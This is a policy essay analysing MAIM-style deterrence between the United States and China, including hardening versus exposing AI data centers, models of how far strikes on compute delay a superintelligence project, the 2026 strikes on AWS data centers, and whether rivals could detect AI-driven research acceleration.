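Suppose that one state's AI project is 12 months ahead of its rival's, and that a successful attack sets an exposed project back by 18 months and a hardened one by 3. The trailing state attacks, and the leader attacks back.

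| Who has hardened | Leader's lead after both attacks |
|---|---|
| Neither state | 12 months |
| Both states | 12 months |
| Only the leader | 27 months |
| Only the trailing state | None; the trailing state is 3 months ahead |

The exchange leaves the gap between the two projects unchanged if they are equally exposed or equally hardened, but if only one side has hardened, that side comes out ahead. Strategists in the 1960s feared a similar effect from a one-sided missile shield, which might have let its owner strike and escape retaliation. On these numbers, supporters of exposure and supporters of protection have each found an arrangement in which attacking doesn't improve a state's position, provided both states adopt it. The danger arises when one state hardens and the other stays exposed.

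An exchange of attacks still delays superintelligence longer when both sides are exposed (18 months) than when both are hardened (3 months). A state that fears the technology itself, or needs time to negotiate, might accept the loss of its own project to get the longer delay. Mueller compares the trailing state to a chess player who is glad to give up a rook for the opponent's queen. Mutual hardening removes that state's option of forcing the longer delay.

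### What would reassure a rival instead

A state that protects its data centers gives up the vulnerability that was supposed to make its promise of restraint believable. Mueller lists deliberate vulnerability among the ways to reassure a rival, but notes that a government can't maximize both protection and the vulnerability that reassures rivals.

Mueller doubts, however, that exposure would reassure anyone much. Vulnerability works as a commitment only if rivals believe they could inflict enough harm. The American AI industry is large, has many duplicate parts, and belongs to private companies, so making it vulnerable enough would be physically and politically hard. In Mueller's view, nuclear vulnerability lasted mainly because physics made missile defense difficult and had little to do with Americans wanting to be vulnerable, and no comparable physical law keeps data centers open to attack.

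The disagreement extends to where data centers should be built. MAIM's supporters would put them far from cities, as the summary *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* recommends, but Mueller mentions putting them near cities as one way to make a threat of retaliation more believable. If likely targets are near civilians, an attacker has more reason to expect a strike to lead to a wider war. A government that did this would be using its own citizens as hostages, as both superpowers did in the Cold War.

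Technical guarantees might reassure a rival without leaving data centers open to attack. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers hardware with built-in limits on how AI can be used. States might use such hardware to guarantee that their AI development won't significantly change the balance of power among them. A looser guarantee would let the balance shift but rule out projects that threaten another state's sovereignty, in particular by undermining its nuclear deterrent.

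The looser guarantee fits the protective strategies well, because it would let a state build a hardened data center and grow rich from it while addressing its rival's worst fear. But the hardware would have to distinguish research that threatens a nuclear deterrent from ordinary work on sensors or materials, and the owner would still possess the chips. Under MACD, breaking the hardware lock leads to an attack on the data center, but a state with hardened data centers would have less to fear from being caught.

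### Hardening in order to win

Another group wants to protect AI projects so that the United States can reach superintelligence first. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. He also argued that a healthy lead would be safer, because it would leave a margin for error and let a country pause when a system behaves strangely, which it couldn't risk with rivals close behind. He thought only American leadership could realistically produce rules to stop the technology from spreading.

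For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) spent a year studying how to protect a superintelligence project and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals and data center executives. They concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI developer. American data centers also rely on Chinese components that could hide surveillance or sabotage devices, and Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips.

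National security professionals have described how the United States could lose the race to superintelligence while leading it. An American company gets close to superintelligence, and China copies what it needs. China then deniably sabotages the company's remaining work while Chinese developers finish the job at home. The scenario is speculative, but it raises a real difficulty for MAIM, which relies on sabotage to stop a race. A spy with enough access to ruin a training run may well have enough to steal the weights, and a rival that steals them before sabotaging the run wins the race instead of stopping it. Leaving data centers exposed only to physical attack would avoid much of this problem, but it would limit rivals to the most escalatory methods.

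Harris and Harris recommend building a new data center with security designed in from the start. They also want the project tied to an offensive intelligence effort that disrupts similar projects abroad, and they expect it to develop AI-powered ways to deny capabilities to adversaries. Their plan is close to what MAIM's proponents fear when a state fortifies its data centers, and it breaks the central pledge of Resilient Equilibrium.

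*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies as a group have a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. Neither this argument nor Aschenbrenner's requires wanting domination for its own sake. But to Beijing, a bunker looks the same whether it protects a defensive project or a bid for supremacy. A state's treatment of foreign projects is better evidence of its intent. A state that hardens its own data centers and sabotages its rivals' is trying to win, but if it leaves theirs alone, it is at least behaving as Mazarr recommends.

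### The danger during construction

Protection may be stable once everyone has it, but it takes time to build. Harris and Harris write that essential infrastructure has lead times of years and that nobody can add security afterward. During those years, a rival can see that it is losing its ability to stop the project, which gives it a reason to attack while it still can.

The strength of that reason depends on what the rival expects. Suppose it sees a 20 percent chance that a state will bid for dominance, and would lose 100 units if the bid succeeded. It has a 90 percent chance of noticing a bid and, while the data centers are exposed, a 90 percent chance of stopping one it notices. If it waits, the chance of a successful bid is 0.2 × (1 − 0.81), or 3.8 percent. Attacking today, with a 90 percent chance of success, would cut that to 2 percent. The attack would reduce the rival's expected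 loss by only 1.8 units, so even a small risk of war makes attacking a bad idea.

Now suppose the state starts hardening, and the rival expects its chance of stopping a bid to fall to 50 percent. Waiting then leaves an 11 percent chance of a successful bid, and attacking today saves 9. The rival should be willing to pay five times as much to attack, although its opinion of the state's intentions hasn't changed. (The example leaves out the cost of a later attack and assumes that a successful attack today ends the danger for good, which makes attacking look better than it is.)

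The same arithmetic supports starting early. If the rival sees only a 2 percent chance of a bid, an attack during construction saves it just 0.9. Mazarr reports that neither government yet seems to expect a sudden strategic defeat, and that most accounts of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual contest in which applying AI matters as much as building the best model. Mueller suggests that China might even prefer to let the Americans reach AGI first and then copy them. If this is right, now is a relatively safe time to build protected sites, and waiting for clear signs of superintelligence would be the worst plan.

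Expectations can change quickly, though. In a crisis exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants advising an American president learned that China had decided on a $200 billion program to achieve AGI within 12 months. A real intelligence report like that could make a sudden defeat seem possible. Mueller advises a leading state with an insecure rival not to oversell the military power of AGI. He recognizes that the American government has limited influence over how people see that power, because companies looking for investment have a strong incentive to promote it.

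### Could both sides harden together?

An agreement to harden in parallel would deal with the most dangerous case, in which only one side is protected. It would also make hardening less alarming. In the earlier example, seeing a rival harden raised a government's estimate of the chance of a bid for dominance from 20 to 69 percent, because peaceful states rarely hardened. If an agreement made peaceful states harden as often as aggressive ones, the estimate would stay at 20 percent.

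The anonymous evaluation of Rideout raises the obvious objection that Beijing could read American hardening as preparation for a breakout or for a technological monopoly. The blogger accuses Frelinger and Mueller of assuming that Chinese leaders share RAND's idea of stability. Mueller partly answers the objection by pointing out that most measures to protect AI infrastructure provide little offensive power. But MAIM's supporters fear the AI that a data center might produce, and purely defensive measures allow time to develop it.

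Rivals can accept visible hardening more easily than concealment. They can see thicker roofs, air defenses and duplicate power lines from a satellite and count the sites that have them, but a hidden data center might contain anything. Mazarr's measures include hiding parts of the AI infrastructure, which works against the transparency he also wants. The 1972 treaty allowed hardened silos but banned deliberate concealment from satellites. Governments that wanted to harden together could copy that rule, so that each could see how much the other had protected, even if it could no longer easily destroy those sites.

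Missile silos also offer an encouraging precedent for telling military projects from civilian ones. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection as Mueller, write that American and Soviet military rockets and space launchers were deployed in the same way in the 1960s. By the 1970s the military had put its missiles in hardened silos at remote sites, while civilian agencies kept their launchers above ground, so anyone could tell them apart. If governments moved military AI to a few hardened sites and left commercial data centers as they are, a rival would know which sites were military.

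Vaynman and Volpe are pessimistic about arms control for AI itself because inspectors would need to see code and data that reveal commercial and military secrets. An agreement about concrete fortifications and air defenses would avoid that problem, since inspectors would not have to enter the data centers. But a worried rival would still not know what the computers are doing, which is its main concern.

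### Protection in practice

Governments and companies have so far done more to protect AI secrets than to protect buildings. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers that would serve the military and intelligence agencies and withstand attacks by the most capable foreign governments. It also proposed a center for sharing information about AI-related threats to critical infrastructure. The standards would cover government work with sensitive data, but companies train most frontier models at commercial sites. Golden Dome, the planned American missile defense, would protect those sites along with the rest of the country if it worked, though it isn't designed specifically for them.

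AI companies have concentrated on protecting their models' weights. Harris and Harris found that most leading American developers had improved their security somewhat since 2024, though not enough to keep out Chinese intelligence. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced stronger protections against theft, such as limits on how fast data can leave its systems. It designed these mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, and did not try to cover the most sophisticated state programs.

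Security at AI data centers today looks rather like what *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends for MAIM, with some protection against criminals and little against a superpower. But it came from cost, haste and the difficulty of the problem rather than from a promise to China, so rivals have no reason to expect it to last.

New construction may be changing the targets more than any security policy is. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute this year, or 2 percent of the country's economic output. Each additional large site means an attacker has more to destroy, and Mueller thinks the size and variety of the American industry already make it hard to attack effectively. Companies get this redundancy as a by-product of growth, but Mueller expects them to resist measures that reduce efficiency and bring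 in no customers, unless the government convinces them of the need.

More sites also mean more dependence on shared systems. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) treats data centers that train and run military AI as plausible targets for physical strikes and for attacks through space, computer networks and the supply chain. A rival could also amplify local anger about data centers and the power and water projects that supply them. Such a campaign might delay a new site by a year without damaging anything, and it isn't clear that thick walls or a pledge against sabotage would protect against it.

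## How far an attack would set a project back

Leaving data centers open to attack restrains a state only if an attack would stop its bid for dominance or delay it long enough to matter. Critics of MAIM have mostly argued about whether governments would dare to attack, and have paid less attention to what an attack would achieve. In 2026 a researcher used a quantitative model to estimate how long the United States or China would need to reach superintelligence after losing much of its compute. The estimated delay was roughly one to five years, even for very large attacks.

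### A model of destroyed compute

The model starts from the amount of "effective compute" that a state needs to train an AI of a given ability. Developers can train a better AI by using more chips or by finding algorithms that need fewer chips for the same result. As Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains, researchers often define effective compute as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software. A company that learns to train the same model with half the chips doubles the effective compute of the chips it already has.

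The milestones come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines a superhuman AI researcher as one that can do all of a company's AI research without people. Superintelligence comes later, when AI surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks by twice as much as they surpass the median professional. The strike model uses the same source to estimate how quickly algorithms improve with a given amount of compute, along with forecasts of the world's chip supply and data on existing data centers. In the model, China starts with about 14 percent of the world's compute, and its share falls to 9 percent by the time of the attack because the United States cuts off some of its supply.

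The researcher then removed some of a country's compute and recalculated when the country would reach each milestone. The smallest attacks destroy either the largest data centers or the chip supply chain. A medium attack destroys both. A sustained attack also destroys new data centers as they open.

Destroying data centers alone only slightly delays when a country reaches superintelligence, even if it loses 90 percent of its compute in a one-time attack. Halting chip production causes a delay almost ten times as long at its peak, because it would probably prevent more than 90 percent of new compute for years. Halting production works best early, because by the time there is clear evidence of very powerful AI, a state will have installed most of the chips it needs.

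A medium attack doesn't increase the maximum delay much, but it remains useful later in the project, because a state that has lost its installed chips depends on new ones again. The sustained attack, which destroys 90 percent of compute at the start and 90 percent of what the country adds each month, is far more effective. In every scenario, though, an attack during the last year before superintelligence causes a delay of at most three years.

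### Why the damage washes out

A country whose compute is growing fast hasn't yet installed most of the chips it will have, and an attack on its data centers can't destroy those. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and plans to triple its stock every year, adding 200 units in the first year and 600 in the second. The table shows how much compute it would have after different attacks if it otherwise kept to its plan. The numbers are illustrative and simpler than those in the strike model.

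| Attack | Compute after one year | Compute after two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 900 |
| 90% of existing compute, once | 210 | 810 |
| 90% of chip production, for two years | 120 | 180 |
| Both | 30 | 90 |
| Both, plus 90% of the new compute that still arrives | 12 | 18 |

After the single attack on data centers, the country has 70 percent of its planned compute within a year and 90 percent within two. If the stock grows by a factor of g each year and an attack destroys a fraction f of it, the time by which the country is late in reaching X times its original compute is, in years,

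log(1 + f/X) / log g.

With g at 3 and f at 0.9, the delay is about seven months if the country needs only as much compute as it had on the day of the attack. The delay falls to three months if it needs three times as much, and to one month for nine times as much. An attack on data centers therefore delays a project most when the country is about to finish it.

Better algorithms would reduce the damage further, because an attacker can't destroy an idea that researchers already have. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the 18 units left after two years of sustained attack could do as much as 162 units could at the start, which is more than the country had before the war. But researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so the attack would slow this progress too. If efficiency only doubled each year, the 18 units could do as much as 72 could at the start.

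### Pooling what survives

The victim's government can also pool the country's remaining chips. In the strike model, this means giving the leading company 90 percent of the chips that survive and of those the country builds afterward. The company stops serving customers and uses all its chips for research. Together, these steps nearly cancel the effect of a medium attack in the model.

Suppose the leading company has 20 of the country's 100 units of compute. The model assumes that serving customers initially takes up 37 percent of such a company's compute, which would leave about 13 units for research. If an attack destroys 90 percent of the country's compute and the government gives the company 9 of the remaining 10 units, the leading project loses less than a third of its compute.

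A smaller attack can even help the project it was meant to stop. If China blockaded Taiwan to cut off America's supply of chips, for example, a frightened American government might give the leading company more compute than it would otherwise have had. Pooling compute this way would protect the country's progress toward superintelligence but badly hurt the rest of its economy, because everyone else would lose most of their AI services.

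### What the estimate depends on

The model's most important assumption is that the victim keeps racing and spends whatever it takes to keep to its construction schedule. The researcher acknowledges that investors and insurers would be reluctant to finance or insure billion-dollar targets, so the government might have to pay. In the example above, if an attack destroys 90 percent of existing compute and the country can then afford only half its planned additions, it reaches 300 units about nine months late instead of three. A government that became unwilling or unable to keep spending would suffer a much longer delay than the model predicts.

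The three-year ceiling also assumes an intelligence explosion that a chip shortage can't delay for long. Only some of the numbers in the AI Futures model rest on data, and its creators describe the rest as intuitive guesses. Their simulations range from a takeoff lasting months to one that stalls until more compute arrives. One of the creators estimates a 60 percent chance of getting from fully automated coding to superintelligence within three years. If the explosion stalled, an attack on compute could cause a much longer delay.

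Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from nearly the opposite assumption, ruling out an explosion driven by software alone. They study the length of the tasks that AI can complete, which has grown exponentially since 2019. In their theory, progress is proportional to the growth of compute, so an attack that halved that growth would halve the rate of progress. They offer some experimental evidence for the theory but call it limited.

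The more AI can improve through software alone, the less an attack on hardware will slow it. This is a problem for MAIM, whose supporters worry most about intelligence recursion. If progress depends heavily on chips, an attack causes a longer delay, but a state is also less likely to pull far ahead without warning. The case for leaving data centers exposed is strongest between these extremes, where recursion is fast enough to frighten rivals but still needs a great deal of compute.

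The strike model is also limited to attacks on compute. Economic sanctions or cyberattacks on a project's software might deter a state at lower risk, but nobody has estimated their effects in the same detail.

### An unequal threat

Leaving data centers exposed matters most when the leading state needs to reassure the one behind it. At present that means the United States reassuring China, but China's threat to destroy American compute is weaker than the American threat to destroy China's. In late 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that the United States had about ten times as much compute as China, worth a lead of one to two years. Destroying 90 percent of American compute would make the two countries equal, but only briefly. If both had planned to triple their original stocks within a year and still added the compute they had planned,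 the United States would have seven times as much as China at the end of that year.

The researcher who built the strike model thinks a Chinese attack on this scale is almost infeasible. China would have to destroy dozens of sites, many more than the United States would have to destroy in China, and its armed forces are less able to operate far from home. Attacking chip production would also hurt China, which relies heavily on imported and smuggled Nvidia chips. If the United States struck back in proportion, China could end up further behind than when it started.

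An American attack on China would be easier, though still enormously difficult and dangerous. Exposure would therefore let the United States stop China more easily than China could stop the United States, the opposite of what an American promise of restraint requires. MACD would partly correct this imbalance by putting American data centers near China, but MAIM would not.

### Delay instead of denial

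An earlier essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher also work, argued that sabotage would delay AI development without preventing it (*Refining MAIM*, 2025). According to the essay, developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to a version saved before it. They would lose time and money but keep most of their work. Physical attacks would be hard to carry out against enough sites, and everyone would see them.

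The essay's main evidence on cyberattacks that destroy equipment is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment program. MIRI says Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. AI hardware is more varied and is run by several companies, which could turn off the power to protect the remaining hardware once they noticed an attack.

Stuxnet is useful evidence that sophisticated sabotage can fall far short of stopping a program. The 11 percent figure is a weaker guide to the most damage an attacker could do, because the worm's creators wanted it to stay hidden. An attacker that didn't mind being discovered might cause more obvious damage, even if it then couldn't use the same method again.

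The essay also draws on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which people play governments and AI companies. Players representing the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's projects. Both countries' projects slowed down but continued. The essay's author had not seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, though he admits the sample is limited.

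Games like these show how informed people expect governments to behave, but the organizers decide how much damage each attack does. The games are also not fully independent of the strike model, because the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, also supplied the model's account of software progress. Their most interesting result is that players began sabotaging each other routinely. MAIM's supporters hope that the threat of sabotage will lead rivals to negotiate, but the players came to accept sabotage as part of the race.

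*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favorable to deterrence but reaches a similar conclusion about its limits. It argues that a permanent halt is implausible because some advances don't depend on large clusters of chips in particular places. It also predicts that AI projects would become much more secure under threat. If that made covert sabotage and cyberattacks useless, rivals would have only missiles left, and MAIM would become dangerously unstable.

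### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

Real attacks on data centers now provide some evidence. On March 1, 2026, at the start of the American and Israeli war on Iran, Iranian drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. A nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

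The buildings suffered structural damage and lost power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused more damage. Two of AWS's three "availability zones" in the Emirates went offline. AWS separates these groups of data centers so that a failure in one won't take down the others. The outages affected banking and payments, according to *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026).

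Recovery took much longer than a typical outage. In early March, AWS warned that recovery would be "prolonged" because of the physical damage, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Iran hit the sites several more times, and Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* later reported that repairs would take months.

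In mid-September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or in one of its three Emirati zones. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) explains that the damage in Bahrain affected several zones, more than AWS had designed its backup arrangements to withstand. The company was still replacing equipment and gave no date for restoring full service.

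Most of Amazon's customers had recovered long before its damaged data centers did. Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that they restored backups or copied surviving data to other regions. Amazon lost the use of several sites for at least half a year, but it could move the work elsewhere, and it continued with plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure. This is roughly what the strike model predicts. But Iran damaged only a small part of one company's network, so the episode can't show how a country would cope with losing 90 percent of its compute.

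These sites also provided general cloud services, and companies did not train frontier models there. A bank's payment system can run on a fairly small number of machines elsewhere, but a frontier training project needs a huge number of specialized chips, and other users already occupy nearly all of them. The project could move only if its owner or its government took chips from those users, which is the pooling that the strike model describes.

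New construction might also be slow. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that large AI data centers often need gigawatts of electricity, and that getting a grid connection can take years in some parts of the United States. But training doesn't need to happen near customers, so a developer could rebuild far from the fighting. It would probably also hurry more than Amazon did, because a cloud company has little reason to rush expensive equipment into a war zone, while a government racing for superintelligence would treat every month as urgent.

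The strikes confirm one of the claims of MAIM's supporters, that large data centers are easy to damage and slow to repair. Since the strikes, the Emirates has begun considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Brookings warns that hardening is costly and may not reliably protect a site against sustained swarms of cheap drones. Still, a country that has already lost data centers is unlikely to reassure its attacker by leaving the next ones exposed.

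### What a delay is worth

A delay of one to three years could be very valuable to the rival that causes it, which might use the time to catch up, develop countermeasures or negotiate. If the rival fears losing control of AI more than losing the race, it may only want to give researchers more time to make AI safe.

The value of that time depends on how each side uses it. An attack would confirm the victim's fear of its rival, and the victim would probably move its project into hardened sites under military control and put security ahead of safety research. If it still won the race, it would have less reason to be generous to its rival. A small attack combined with an offer to talk might avoid some of this, but under the strike model, a small attack wouldn't delay the project much.

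The setback also depends on the method of attack. An attacker could disrupt a project without destroying its chips, which is less provocative but lets compute pile up. Davidson warned that Plan A would do the same. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models slowdowns and pauses in AI development, finds that restraint in general has this problem.

*Agreements Have a Clock* also distinguishes the danger of running a powerful model, which adds up every month, from the danger of training a stronger one with unknown properties. A delay reduces the danger from training if researchers use the time to learn how to train the next model safely. It does not reduce the danger from the existing model, which continues for as long as that model is running. A rival that waits until a dangerous model exists before attacking may therefore gain less safety than the length of the delay suggests.

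As a deterrent, delay is weaker still, because a state that expects to recover may race anyway. In the first section's example, W was the value of a successful race, S the value of restraint, F the value of a failed race, and q the chance that a rival disables the project. That calculation assumed that a disabled project never wins. Now let r be the chance that the state recovers and wins despite the attack. It prefers restraint only if

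q > (W − S) / [(1 − r)(W − F)].

Suppose again that W is 100 and S is 50, and that F is 45 because the state stands to lose only its project. If r is zero, the threshold is 91 percent, as before. If r is above about 9 percent, the right-hand side exceeds 1, and even a certain attack won't deter it. (The example treats a late victory as being worth as much as an early one, which makes racing look somewhat better than it is.)

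The size of r depends mainly on whether the delay exceeds the state's lead. A state six months ahead that loses two years will probably be overtaken, unless it sets its rival back by as much in return. A state three years ahead might lose two and still win. The threat is therefore less effective the longer a state's lead, which is also when its rivals have the most to fear.

MIRI points out that leaders may be more cautious than such a calculation implies. The near-certain loss of a huge investment might deter a government even if racing looked better on average. But a government that believes its survival depends on reaching superintelligence first may take the gamble, and MIRI doubts that delay alone would stop it. MIRI concludes that the threat would have to include wider punishment or come much earlier, when a state is still making advanced chips or gathering them into data centers.

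If an attack also punished the country by wrecking its commercial AI, so that F was 20, the certainty of an attack would deter the state as long as its chance of recovering and winning was below 37.5 percent. Pooling would increase this penalty, because the government would take the surviving chips from everyone else. But a rival that threatens a country's whole economy to delay one project also gives that country much more reason to retaliate.

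## Whether a rival would see the danger in time

Exposed data centers restrain a race only if rivals know when to attack them. In the example from the first section, lowering the chance of detection from 90 to 80 percent was enough to make racing the better choice. A rival therefore needs a red line, meaning an activity or threshold that triggers its response, and has to notice when a state crosses it. The exposed state needs this too, because a rival that can't distinguish restraint from a secret race may attack its data centers even if it keeps its promise, which leaves it little reason to do so.

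### Seven conditions for deterrence

David Abecassis of MIRI, who also doubted in *Refining MAIM* that sabotage could stop a project, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line. A state must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing it, and rivals must be able to monitor it and communicate it clearly. Two concern the threat. The state must believe that its rivals are both able and willing to carry it out. The threatened harm must also outweigh what the state hopes to gain. Finally, the state must respond to potential harms and gains, though it needn't be perfectly rational.

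Abecassis illustrates the idea with American efforts to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Washington is deliberately vague about what it would do, but the implicit red line is the start of a large-scale attack, which nobody could miss.

MAIM's supporters would draw the line at intelligence recursion, and Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. This meets the first condition if recursion is the only fast route to superintelligence. But a state that has started a recursion may be close to its goal. Abecassis thinks this is about as late as a rival could respond, so the rival would need extremely precise monitoring and would have to react very quickly.

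The other two conditions are harder to meet, because recursion develops gradually out of ordinary AI-assisted research. *When AI builds itself*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes the process. Anthropic's staff wrote their own code until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and later let AI agents edit whole files. Agents now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the last step, "closing the loop", models would build and train their own successors. Anthropic gives no date for this. No step is as obvious as an invasion. Abecassis compares this gradual progress to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor advances in such small steps that none clearly justifies a response.

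Rivals could draw the line earlier, at the abilities that make recursion possible, but that would restrict a lot of ordinary commercial work, because a model that is excellent at programming will probably be useful for AI research too. Developers also can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at a particular task. Further training or better software around a finished model can make it much more capable, so a model might pass an inspection and cross the line months later.

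### Missed breakthroughs and false alarms

A government that watches for recursion can miss it or see it where there is none. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that either mistake could be disastrous. The United States might notice China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotage what turns out to be a national cloud computing service. Or it might overlook a new model architecture and let China reach superintelligence first.

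Arnold thinks MAIM relies too heavily on chips, compute and data centers, which are fairly easy to observe but imperfect measures of progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed much less money and infrastructure than the leading American ones, partly because of better algorithms. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them. A government that had counted only DeepSeek's chips would have underestimated the company.

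Spies could look for better algorithms directly, but they would have to cover at least a dozen American frontier developers, many of them with several sites. Chinese companies have close ties to their government and are probably harder to infiltrate. Spying also creates suspicion. An agent who can monitor a project can usually steal from it, so the state being watched can't easily tell whether its rival is checking a promise or trying to win the race. A state that is racing also has a reason to spread false information that makes its project look less advanced.

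A government watching a rival's AI project could fail to stop a recursion or could attack an innocent project, and reducing the risk of one mistake usually raises the risk of the other. Suppose that failing to stop a recursion would be nine times as bad for the government as attacking an innocent project, and that an attack always works. It should then attack whenever it thinks a recursion is more than 10 percent likely. At that level of suspicion, nine out of ten attacks would hit an innocent project. The more a government fears total defeat, the weaker the evidence it will act on. Arnold describes how this could become a spiral, in which each side expects the other to attack on suspicion and so wants to attack first.

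As Hendrycks and Khoja point out, poor visibility would make any race dangerous. Leaving data centers exposed makes the problem worse because attacks are more likely to succeed. If hardening halved an attack's chance of success in this example, the government would have to be about 18 percent sure before attacking. Leaving data centers open to attack therefore requires better monitoring than protecting them does.

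### Inspection by threat

Abecassis argues that MAIM's proposal to demand inspections by threatening sabotage is circular. A government threatens to attack if its rival crosses the red line, but it can't tell when that happens without inspectors, so the rival can refuse them and keep working. The ABM Treaty mostly avoided this problem because each side could use satellites to spot the other's large radars without permission.

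A government could avoid this circularity by making the refusal itself its red line, since a refusal is easy to see. It would then have to be willing to attack data centers that might be doing nothing dangerous. Abecassis considers broader threats like this, including threats against assets unrelated to AI. He warns that states would have reason to resist such blackmail, and that a government should be very suspicious of any information obtained this way.

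Hendrycks and Khoja expect fear of an all-out race to make governments accept inspections, and then no one would have to prove a breach first. This is the better answer to the circularity, but it works best when neither side expects to win. A leader that expects a lasting advantage is the state whose promise of restraint most needs checking, but Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that such a leader has little incentive to accept monitoring, while a state behind in AI may welcome it.

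### Whether a vague line can deter

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without a precise red line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't specified how destructive it would have to be, but no one has taken down the American power grid. Laws often use vague terms such as "reasonable" and still constrain people. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold can be too vague, and give "AGI" as an example. They would start with a somewhat ambiguous line and clarify it through regular talks about how each government would respond to specific developments. If the talks failed, an early act of sabotage would show the other side that it had gone too far.

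In these examples only the response is uncertain, but a government watching a foreign AI project may not even know that recursion has begun. If the power grid failed, everyone would know, and the American government could decide afterward how serious it was. A court also hears the evidence before it decides what was reasonable. Vagueness could still make a cautious state stop well short of recursion, but it leaves a determined one plenty of room to advance in steps too small to provoke a response. Regular talks are more promising because they could at least establish which developments alarm each side, though each would still need a way to check what the other was doing.

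Abecassis thinks a recursion might move too quickly for rivals to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave plenty of time for sabotage. In Barnett and Scher's example, rivals needed four months to detect a breach, decide what to do and act, so they could stop a recursion that took a year but not one that took three months. If recursion proves too close to superintelligence, Hendrycks and Khoja would use inspections to enforce earlier red lines that leave more margin. That is sensible, but their solution would then depend on inspections that rivals have not yet agreed to.

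### What outsiders could see at Anthropic

The best evidence on how visible a recursion would be comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, to AI.

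A rival that measured only an AI company's results would see a much smaller change than the one taking place inside the company, because a doubling in the rate of progress implies a much larger change in how researchers work. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, explains this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose that better software and more hardware each used to supply half of all progress. If hardware keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Software research depends on both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute stays the same, tripling the rate requires nine times as much labor. Progress also uses up the easier ideas, so Cotra puts the present speed-up of Anthropic's researchers at around ten times, though she stresses that this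 is very uncertain. Staff there informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

Even the doubling was hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who looked only at public models could have argued that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. He also notes that METR's team had not expected the acceleration to be so large. Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

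A foreign government would still have had some warning. In a September report on one of its models, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. It has also said its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But a secret government project would not make such disclosures. Anthropic chose to publish these figures and give METR access, and it had to tell investors about its risks because it was about to sell shares to the public.

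Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers go faster. Any company would have this problem, since the facts that would best warn a rival could also help it catch up. If Harris and Harris are right about Chinese penetration of American developers, spies may have obtained some of these facts anyway.

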